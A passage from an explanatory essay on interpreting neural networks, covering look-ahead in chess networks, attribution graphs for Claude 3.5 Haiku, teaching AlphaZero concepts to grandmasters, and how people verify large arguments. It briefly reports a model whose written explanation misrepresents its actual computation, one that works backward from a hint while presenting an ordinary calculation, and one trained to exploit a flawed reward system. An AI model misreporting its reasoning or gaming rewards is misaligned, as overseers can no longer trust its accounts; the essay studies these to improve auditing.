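They also found part of the route that the information takes. Networks of this type move information between squares using many attention heads, each with a weight for every pair of squares. One head often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting that head's weight for those two squares to zero, one of about 1.5 million weights, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles. That is a large effect for one weight, but it was smaller in most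 puzzles, so the network probably has other routes. In a broader test, the researchers stopped the network from taking into account what the piece could do after its third move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move.

These experiments are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it looks ahead in every position, and they cannot say exactly how it does so. They also followed only one line of moves in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares several.

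#### Competing lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to later moves and found traces of the fifth move and very faint traces of the seventh. The results varied a lot with the type of position. For instance, no single attention head had a strong effect in puzzles where the first three moves all land on different squares.

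Cruz then looked at 609 puzzles with two good continuations, to which the network gave roughly equal probabilities. Disrupting the activations for the third move of one continuation often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, so its choice depended partly on later moves. This resembles the comparison of moves A and B in the Go example, except that the network stores no estimated chance of winning for each line. Because Cruz selected evenly matched continuations, it is less clear what happens when one move is much better than the rest.

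Patching the square of the opponent's reply had little direct effect, although probes could detect the reply in the activations. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of looking ahead, because a human player's calculation depends heavily on that reply. Jenner and colleagues, who saw the same result, suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

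#### Solutions that the network discards

A calculation found inside a network may not have determined the output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used a method called the logit lens, which feeds the activations from a middle layer directly into the network's final step to show which move it would play if it stopped there. In thousands of chess puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some middle layer, but the complete network played a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", nearly half of which end in checkmate.

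In the earlier tests, repeated on these positions, the look-ahead seemed to work normally, with somewhat smaller effects. The network estimates the chance of winning separately from choosing a move, and in 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move.

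Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they adjusted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it found the right move in 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. The adjustment may do more than recover solutions the network had already found. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network also solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had got right, perhaps because more aggressive play suits puzzles. But it solved 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles in the same set, and this large difference supports their explanation.

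An investigator who found only the look-ahead in one of these positions would predict the wrong move. To explain why the network played a quiet move instead of the sacrifice, they would also need to know what the last layers do.

### From activations to a graph

The chess researchers knew what a future move was and could guess where to look for it. With a language model, investigators often don't know in advance which concepts matter. Individual neurons, the network's smallest computing units, are not much help because most respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

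Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get round this by training a new set of components, called features, to imitate part of the model. A language model has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and processing layers, which work on the information at each token. The features replace only the processing layers. Their training minimises

(error in imitating the model) + λ × (penalty for active features)

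With a larger λ, fewer features are active at once, which makes the result easier to read but usually less accurate. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest set has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token. Researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active. One feature might be active when the text mentions Texas, and another just before the model names a capital city.

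The researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are mostly active features, and its connections show how much each one contributes to others:

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose three features feed into one for "rabbit". A rhyme feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2. An animal feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.0, and a third feature with an activation of 1 and a weight of −0.3 subtracts 0.3. The "rabbit" feature receives 1.9 in total and becomes active if that is above its threshold. The contributions can be added like this because the researchers keep the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run.

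The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep the parts that most affect the output and group similar features by hand. The simplified graph describes an imitation of the model, so they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or strengthening groups of features in the real model.

### A rhyme from start to finish

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since it produces one token at a time, it could have written most of the line before choosing a last word that rhymed and made sense. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected this and set out to show that the model did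 not plan ahead.

Researchers traced backwards from the last word of the second line to find its causes. Some of the most important were features active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "it" at the end of the first line activated features for rhymes with that sound. These activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features then contributed to the model's choice of the last word.

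Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the real model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a new line ending in "habit". Adding a feature for "green", taken from another poem, produced a sensible line that ended in "green" but did not rhyme. Pushing the ending towards "green" at other tokens had no effect on the last word.

The candidate words also affected the middle of the line. In a separate graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which suits a line about being like a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model moved towards wording that suited "habit" instead.

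The researchers also added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem about a bot named Claude then included the line "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". Another published success ended in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature seems to represent something broader than that word. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the method may have missed some planned words.

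"Habit" is a rejected alternative in a stronger sense than any word found by resampling, because its features were active in the original run before anyone intervened. The researchers could make the model end on "green", but nothing suggests that it was ever a candidate for this couplet. Intervening on a feature can show that it changes the output, but only the original activations show which options were already present.

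Those activations do not include a reason for the choice. To explain why the model wrote "rabbit" rather than "habit", an investigator would have to compare what contributed to each word. The rhyme supported both, so it cannot explain the difference, but the mention of a carrot might.

Graphs can also reveal that a model's explanation of its answer does not match how it computed that answer. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95. The graph showed one set of features estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. In a harder problem, the researchers gave the model a hint about the answer and found that it worked backwards from the hint to an intermediate result that would lead to it. The model's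 written steps presented that result as an ordinary calculation.

### What the graphs cost and leave out

The published examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Investigators have to explain the output that caused the problem, so they can't move on to another prompt when a graph makes no sense, as researchers can.

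The work is also slow. A trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes, but understanding the overall picture usually takes one to two hours, and testing it takes longer. Anthropic says the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. A graph normally explains one token of output. The chains of thought that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so interpreting one graph per sentence would take 144 to 288 hours, or roughly four to seven working weeks. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every graph is readable and that graphs get no harder to interpret as the text gets longer.

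Features do not capture all of the computation. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reproduce the output of the processing layers with an average error of 21.7 per cent on a normalised scale. Ameisen and colleagues also tested a smaller model on a set of prompts with the easy ones removed, and the version built from features predicted the same next token as the original for only half of the prompts. To make up the difference, the researchers add error nodes to the graph for each prompt. These nodes correct the totals, but nobody can interpret them. When someone asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. This is a problem because strange inputs are often the ones that need investigating.

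Making a graph small enough to read removes still more. Ameisen and colleagues cut one graph, for a prompt about an acronym, down to several sizes. They scored each version by the fraction of the input to its important nodes that came from the remaining features.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The graphs also treat attention as given, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. When a multiple-choice question asked what year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model had picked out 1945. The chess experiments suggest that this limitation can be serious. One of their main findings concerned an attention head that links two particular squares, and a graph of this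 kind could show the information arriving but not why the head had connected those squares.

Sometimes a model produces an output because a feature was inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active unless a familiar name suppresses them. A familiar name may suppress them even when the model has little other information about the person, and the model may then invent an answer. An ordinary graph omits this cause because it shows only active features. The researchers found it by comparing a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan with one about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. Investigators could use the same approach, but they would first have to think of a suitable comparison.

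Interventions confirm the main effects in the published cases but check the details only roughly. Researchers usually change groups of features at once and choose the layer where this has the greatest effect. They may also have to push activations well outside their normal range, in one experiment to six times the ordinary level.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* raises a more basic doubt about whether these features show the steps a network actually takes. In a small logical network whose workings were already known, cross-layer transcoder features represented a calculation with several successive steps as a sum of one-step calculations. They reproduced the network's outputs but not its intermediate steps, and common penalties for active features encouraged this error. The evidence that this also happens in real language models is still preliminary.

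When Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, its graph has one route to Austin through Texas and another directly from Dallas. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento, which is good evidence for the route through Texas. The direct route could be a real shortcut in the model, or the features could have combined several steps into one.

### Automated readers

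Labeling 30 million features by hand, at one minute each, would take a person working full-time about 250 years. Researchers already use language models to score how interpretable features are, and producing the graphs is becoming routine. Anthropic (2025) released free tools for making them from popular models that anyone can download. Lin (2025) reports in *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* that the public website that hosts them soon allowed interventions too. The main remaining burden is the time people spend interpreting each graph, and Anthropic suggests that AI might help with this for longer texts.

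Automation would remove the time limit only if people could rely on the results without redoing the work. Even experts mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but at first they thought it was for sums ending in 5, because of the text that followed it. Addition is unusually easy to check because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the researchers could plot the feature's activity for every one. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so a similar mistake about a refusal feature would be much harder to find.

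Small error rates also add up. If an explanation relies on 20 labels and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, there is a 36 per cent chance that all of them are right. Checking a random sample of labels would show how often the automated reader makes mistakes, but not which labels in the explanation are wrong.

Interventions avoid part of the problem because their results don't depend on anyone's interpretation of a graph. If an automated reader claims that certain features made the model write "rabbit", a person can suppress those features and count how often the ending changes. The reader should have to make its prediction first, or it could try many interventions and report only those that worked. Lindsey and colleagues followed a similar rule, choosing their labels and groups before measuring the effects. Such checks could save a lot of time.

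Interventions are much less useful for checking that an explanation includes everything important. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of the model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to get high scores from a flawed scoring system, which rewarded it for putting chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features for the scoring system's flaws changed the answer to "vegetables", which seems to confirm that those features caused it. The intervention did not reveal the stronger contributions that the graph showed from features for ordinary cooking, probably because training had also linked recipes to chocolate directly.

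An automated reader cannot propose a test for a cause it has overlooked. The AI assistants in the Hugging Face investigation, for example, at first overlooked the falsified transcripts. Researchers could estimate how often a reader misses causes by training models with known hidden influences, as in the chocolate example, and counting how many it finds. This count might overstate the reader's ability, because planted influences may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training.

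## Turning a machine's strategy into human knowledge

Researchers who label a feature "Texas" or "rabbit" are matching it to a concept they already have. A machine that plays chess better than any person may use ideas that no existing label fits. People might still learn to use such an idea, even if they can't say exactly what it is.

In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie published three standards for learning programs, the strictest of which tests whether a person has learned from the machine. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) sets them out. A program meets the weak standard if its predictions improve with more data, as most machine learning does. It meets the strong standard if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. The ultra-strong standard requires the program to teach a person, who must then perform better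 than they would have by studying the same data alone.

It is easy to forget to compare a computer's lessons with studying alone. A chess player who gets better at a set of puzzles after a lesson might have improved just as much by spending the same hours on the puzzles without it.

### New chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be accurately predicted from its activations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people do not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the grandmasters' scores in more detail.

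The search began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program chose different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61 per cent against the other. An idea that separates them is probably one AlphaZero learned late in training, so it is unlikely to be elementary.

For each position, AlphaZero's tree search provides the line it chose and other lines that it examined and rated lower. If the chosen line follows some plan and a rejected line does not, the activations along the two lines should differ in whatever way the network represents that plan. The researchers looked for this difference in the form of a vector v, a list containing one number for each activation in a layer:

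minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t ≤ T

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines, and T is the length of the lines. The score v · z is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the matching number in v. The chosen line must score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the numbers in v, ignoring minus signs, and keeping it small tends to set most of them to zero.

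Suppose a layer had only three activations, and after one move they were 2, 1 and 5 in the chosen line and 2, 4 and 3 in the rejected line. The vector (0, 0, 1) uses only the third activation, so it gives the chosen line a score of 5 and the rejected line a score of 3. If the chosen line also scores higher at every later step, the third activation may represent the idea behind the plan. One layer the researchers studied has 16,384 activations. Taken literally, the formula would also accept a vector of all zeros, so the calculation must also require some minimum difference between the two scores.

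Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branched off a move or two later. Each added line brings its own inequalities, so a vector is less likely to fit by accident.

#### Choosing which concepts to teach

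Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas, or quirks of a single position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They chose the latest version that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They then trained it to imitate the finished program on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

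After 50 rounds of training on a small set of examples, the student networks that passed reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. A student that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so copying a stronger player does not fully explain the benefit.

The researchers then checked whether the concepts were new to people. They ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the same network and compared the activation patterns. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent patterns and the human games 7,857, although the positions were about equally varied. For each concept, the researchers tried to rebuild its vector from the main patterns in each set of games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave a smaller error than the human ones, however many patterns they used.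 This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. At these rates, about 240 of 10,000 candidates would pass the teaching test and 175 would pass both tests.

"New" here means rare in AlphaZero's representations of human games, so a grandmaster might know a "new" idea well but seldom have a chance to play it. The filter is still useful because the alternative would be to ask experts whether an idea nobody can describe seems new to them.

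One of the surviving concepts shows how little AlphaZero's play can differ from ordinary play. In one position, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only change was that Black's pawn had advanced one square. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for two lesser pieces. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. If the pawn had not moved, White would be lost.

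A player can easily follow this explanation, but it is much harder to say what that position has in common with the others that illustrate the same concept. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, often by improving where the pieces stand, and they warn that their description may not capture it fully. They also mapped its connections to concepts people had already named, and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces.

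#### The grandmasters' scores

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first tried to find the best move in positions illustrating three or four concepts, with four positions per concept. They then studied the same positions with the lines AlphaZero chose, and finally tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were or which positions shared a concept.

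| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44 per cent, which would be 7 out of 16. Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

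The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the result very unlikely to be chance, but that error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is still probably more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests. A cruder check ignores the ties and compares the eight rises and two falls with ten coin tosses, which would produce at least eight heads about 5 per cent of the time.

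A bigger problem is that the study had no control group of comparable players. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answers tended to be quiet, strange-looking moves, and started looking for such moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but they think it is less likely with players at this level, who already look for unobvious ideas, than with weaker players. The experiment with student networks included the necessary comparison. The human experiment could have done the same by having a second group of grandmasters study equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the concepts in the final test. However, there are few world champions to recruit, and each position took them a long time.

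The scoring also counts AlphaZero's move as the only correct answer. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so its moves are generally good, but some positions may have a second move that is nearly as good. A grandmaster who understood the concept but applied it differently would therefore score lower than one who had only learned to predict AlphaZero's moves. Measuring how much each answer reduced the chance of winning, as researchers have done with Go professionals, would distinguish a slightly different choice from a real mistake.

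Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems fair. If the result holds up with a control group, it would complicate Michie's scheme, in which a program has to write down what it has learned before it can teach it, because the grandmasters received only examples and no rule. Their comments suggest that they could follow the individual plans and found them clever, but this doesn't show that they could state what connects the plans.

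### A strategy that outlives the machine

A strategy becomes part of human knowledge only if people can pass it on without going back to the machine. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can do this, with 1,155 participants recruited online, and included a comparison group.

The participants made ten moves through a network of 12 nodes. Each link between nodes raised or lowered their score, and they could see only the links leading out of their current node. The best links were worth 400 points, but a player had to accept at least three losses of 50 to reach them. This strategy could earn up to 2,650 points (7 × 400 − 3 × 50), while always taking the largest immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 (10 × 200). People tend to avoid losses, so the researchers expected few participants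 to discover the better strategy.

The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other fifteen, three players in the first generation were machines, which trained on 1,000 networks in about five minutes. The people in that generation completed six in the same time. The machines also went over their networks repeatedly, completing 20,000 practice rounds in all.

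Each person in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. They watched the chosen player solve four networks, repeated the moves, and tried each network themselves. Then they solved four new networks for the next generation to watch.

None of the 195 people in the first generation found the better strategy. Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations found it, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90 per cent of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. The strategy survived to the last generation in nine of the 15 mixed populations, although machines took part only in the first.

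The average advantage over human-only populations also shrank, from 405 points in the second generation to 229 in the fifth. The researchers classified each population by its best performers, so one person in each generation could be enough to preserve the strategy. That makes nine out of 15 weaker evidence that many people learned it, but it also shows why groups can retain something that is hard to learn. If each of eight people has only a 30 per cent chance of picking up a strategy, the chance that all eight fail is 0.7⁸, or about 6 per cent, and the next generation can choose to learn from whoever succeeded.

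#### Following a rule without knowing the reason

The participants also described in writing how they approached the task. In the mixed populations, about 30 to 50 per cent of the people in each later generation mentioned accepting losses on purpose. Almost nobody did in the human-only populations, except in the one where someone had discovered the strategy.

Some of the rest were probably copying a strategy they did not understand, but others never learned it, and a few may have known it without mentioning it. Measuring the gap properly would require knowing how many people used the strategy but failed to describe it, which Brinkmann and colleagues do not report.

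The participants learned more than a sequence of moves. Nobody saw the same network twice, so anyone who did well on the final networks had learned something that worked in new cases. That could be as simple as a rule like "take the losses first". The rule works because the network has hidden levels, and the links worth 400 leave only from the highest one. A person could follow the rule for the whole experiment without suspecting that the levels existed.

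The experiment could not show whether people understood why the rule worked or had only learned the rule. In about 9 per cent of the networks the researchers generated, taking the largest immediate reward worked better than always taking a loss first, and they left those networks out. Those networks would be the most revealing test of understanding, since someone who knew about the levels might notice when the losses led nowhere, while someone who knew only the rule would keep taking them.

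#### Three conditions for taking over a strategy

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that machines have a lasting effect on how people solve problems only when people would rarely find the machine's strategy on their own, can learn it and pass it on, and can easily see its advantage. In pilot experiments, people discovered the simpler strategies without a machine. Strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves were too complex for them to learn and pass on.

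A simulation supports the third condition. When simulated learners copied the most successful player they saw, adding machines to the first generation helped them discover and keep difficult strategies. When they copied someone at random, the machines made no lasting difference. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but the logic is simple, since good strategies spread no faster than bad ones if learners can't tell them apart.

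The task made that easy by displaying every player's average score. Go players have no such score for a single move, so they have to rely on a program's estimated chance of winning, which persuades only those who trust the program.

The second condition is probably the hardest to meet outside the laboratory. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. Biologists use its predictions as a tool, but the program has not so far given them new intuitions about how proteins fold.

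### Perfect play without an explanation

Chess endgames offer an older and more extreme example. An endgame database lists every possible position with a small number of pieces, along with the result of perfect play and how many moves it takes. A computer builds one by working backwards from all the checkmates. It finds every position from which a player can deliver checkmate in a single move, then every position in which all the opponent's moves lead to one of those, and so on until it finds no more. Databases now cover all endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings, a total of more than 400 trillion positions.

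Such a database is a nearly ideal record. It gives an exact value for every rejected alternative, and those values can be fully verified. A program that uses it hides no calculation because it only looks up the answer. But the database contains no intermediate steps. It can show that one move wins in 40 and another only draws, but a player who wants to know why will find only more lines of perfect moves.

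Strong chess players have found endgame databases surprisingly little help. In the 1970s Walter Browne, a US champion, played a queen against a database defending with a rook. Experts considered this an easy win, and the database could do it in 31 moves. Browne failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allowed. After studying the ending, he tried again from another position and captured the rook on his fiftieth move.

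Databases have corrected human knowledge more easily than they have extended it. For over a century, chess books taught that a knight could often hold out against two bishops. A database showed in the 1980s that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take them 66 moves. Players could accept that result at once, but learning how to win was harder. In the 1990s the grandmaster John Nunn published three books analysing more than twenty kinds of database endings. He found the patterns he explained by studying the lines himself, and he was confident that explanations that were easier to understand would continue to appear.

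#### The human window

*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes Michie's explanation that people can understand only methods that balance memory and calculation within a range he called the human window. A database is outside this window because it requires almost no calculation but far too much memory. A program that searches through millions of lines is also outside it, because its instructions may fit on a few pages but require more calculation than anyone could carry out.

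A rule that chess beginners learn is well inside the window. When a lone king must stop a pawn from reaching the far side of the board, the player imagines a square with one side running from the pawn to the end of its path. If the king can step into this square on its next move, it will normally catch the pawn. The rule replaces a large number of database entries with one sentence that a player can apply by glancing at the board.

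Computers face the same trade-off, with different limits. Michie compared three ways for a computer to classify difficult chess positions. Searching ahead took 7.67 milliseconds and 2,100 words of memory (small fixed-size units of storage). Looking the answer up took 1.12 milliseconds but needed 67,700 words. A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that a program had learned from examples, took 0.96 milliseconds and 2,500 words, by far the best combination of speed and memory. That efficiency does not put the tree inside the human window, because a tree of that size could involve hundreds of questions, in an order that makes no sense to a chess player.

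People might learn more from AlphaZero's games than from an endgame database, perhaps because of how the two store information. A database can store each position separately, without using general ideas. A neural network has far too few parameters to do that, so it must use the same features in many positions. Schut and colleagues looked for their concepts among these shared features. Researchers could train a network to predict the contents of an endgame database and apply the same method to it, though some endings may have no general features to find.

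### Rules that a machine writes for people

AlphaZero's concepts came without a description, and the databases came without concepts. Some learning programs produce explicit rules instead. Muggleton and colleagues work on inductive logic programming, in which a program receives examples and background facts and produces a definition in formal logic. They give this short program, here put into words:

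p(X, Y) is true if p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y) are true
p1(X, Y) is true if X is the father of Y
p1(X, Y) is true if X is the mother of Y

The symbol p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent", so p(John, Harry) is true if John is the father of Mary and Mary is the mother of Harry. A reader who notices these meanings can work this out from ordinary knowledge of families, while one who doesn't must work through the symbols.

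Muggleton and colleagues turned this sort of question into a measure modelled on schoolchildren's reading tests. They define a program's comprehensibility to a group of people as how accurately, on average, the group's members classify new cases after briefly studying the program, without looking at it again. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) cites this definition to counter the claim that interpretability has no mathematical definition. The measure is closely related to simulatability, since both measure what a person can do with an explanation rather than whether they like it.

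In their first experiment, comprehensibility depended on how complex a program was and whether it contained unnamed concepts such as p1. The second experiment used a learning program called Metagol to test Michie's ultra-strong standard directly. People who saw only examples could not work out the concept, a relationship between things, but people who received Metagol's definition applied it correctly. Some concepts are therefore hard for people to discover but easy to use once explained, as the first two of Brinkmann and colleagues' conditions require. The concepts in these experiments were small enough to express in a short logic program, so the result is little evidence of whether the same could work for AlphaZero.

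Unnamed concepts are awkward for readers, but they can make rules much shorter. Without the concept of a parent, the program above would need four rules for grandparents (a father's father, a father's mother and so on) and eight for great-grandparents. With the concept, it needs one rule for each, plus the two that define a parent. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* uses the same effect to explain why some orders of lessons work better than others. Someone who has already learned the smaller concept has a shorter definition to learn next and fewer possibilities to consider. AlphaZero's concepts are rather like p1 before anyone has recognised it as "parent", and the map connecting them to named concepts was an attempt to find names for them.

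The structure of the rules also affects how well people understand them. Muggleton and colleagues describe an experiment in which people explained in writing what a set of machine-learned rules meant. They were three times as accurate with independent rules as with an ordered list, and needed less time and fewer words. In an ordered list, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so the reader has to keep those in mind too.

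#### When a correct rule does harm

A machine's rule can be correct and still make people worse at a task. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) tested this by teaching machine-learned rules to people playing two simple games. The rules did harm when the set of possible rules was too large for a person to learn from, and when they offered no shortcuts for applying them. Only short, easily applied rules helped. The study calls the range in which rules help a "cognitive window", a more precise version of Michie's idea.

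Checking that a rule is correct does not show that it will help a person who tries to use it. In noughts and crosses, for example, a player who never wants to lose could follow the rule "consider every move, every reply and every answer to that reply, and choose a move that cannot lose". The rule is correct, and a computer could follow it without a mistake, but a person who tries to follow it in their head will soon lose track. They would probably do better with a rough habit such as taking the centre and blocking threats.

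Language models can restate the formal definitions of such rules in ordinary words and add examples. However, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), which shares its main title with the 2018 paper, concludes that their explanations are not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner decides which examples to ask about. Clearer wording does not reduce the number of steps a person has to carry out, and it can hide a step that the model has left out.

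*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls the Metagol experiment the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning and argues that programs that do science should aim for the same standard. It adds that different scientists may need different explanations. The 2018 definition allows for this because it measures comprehensibility for a particular group of people. Almost everyone knows what a parent is, but a program's discovery about a chemical reaction might make sense to a chemist who has spent years on similar reactions and mean nothing to a colleague who hasn't.

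## Dividing the scrutiny among many people

If a chemist can follow one part of a machine's reasoning and a statistician another, together they may be able to reconstruct what neither could alone. Several people can also check the same passage. If 19 people read a flawed argument, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing the flaw, there is a 98.6 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

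That only works if all 19 read the whole argument. If they split it up to keep pace with a fast-writing system, each passage has only one reader, who has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a flaw in it.

### Why extra people help less and less

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The formula named after him gives the overall gain:

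speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

Here n is the number of processors and s is the share of the work that they can't divide. The same arithmetic is a useful analogy for people sharing a task. They can easily divide up reading logs and checking single steps, but mostly can't divide up seeing how the steps fit together, because whoever does that has to know about all of them.

Suppose a reconstruction would take one person 100 days, including ten days of working out how the pieces fit. Nineteen people could split the other 90 days' work and finish it in 4.7 days, but the ten days' work can't be split, so the whole job would take 14.7 days. That is 6.8 times as fast as one person, and adding more people could never make it more than ten times as fast.

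| People | 2% cannot be shared | 10% cannot be shared | 30% cannot be shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 times as fast | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 19 | 14.0 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 33.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 50 | 10 | 3.3 |

The formula probably overstates how much adding people helps. It leaves out the time they spend briefing each other, and 19 people form 171 pairs who might need to talk. It also assumes that someone can do the undivided part given enough time. When METR and Redwood's investigators handed their reading to AI assistants, for example, three people still had to make sense of over a thousand pages of analysis. If the undivided part is too complex for anyone, extra people do not help with it.

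### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians have long checked arguments that are too big for one person. In 1611, Johannes Kepler proposed that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramids greengrocers make of oranges, where the spheres fill about 74 per cent of the space. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof, written partly with his student Samuel Ferguson, that consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The text reduced the problem to several thousand possible local arrangements of spheres, and the programs showed that none does better than the pyramid.

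*Annals of Mathematics* recruited a panel of 12 referees, led by the Hungarian mathematician Gábor Fejes Tóth. They ran a long seminar on the proof and worked on it for about four years. Fejes Tóth then reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would not be able to certify the proof in future either.

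MacPherson also explained where the 99 per cent came from. The referees had checked many individual statements, some of which took weeks, and found every one correct. This is good evidence that Hales was careful, but weaker evidence that the proof contained no fatal error. If a proof has 10,000 steps and one of them is wrong, referees who check 1,000 steps at random have only a 10 per cent chance of finding it. The panel surely did better, because experts know where mistakes tend to occur, but nobody can say how much better. The *Annals* published a shortened version of the proof in 2005.

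Hales wanted more than 99 per cent certainty, so in 2003 he started a project to write out the whole proof for a proof assistant, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. He expected this to take about 20 years of work. The project finished in August 2014, and the paper describing it has 22 authors.

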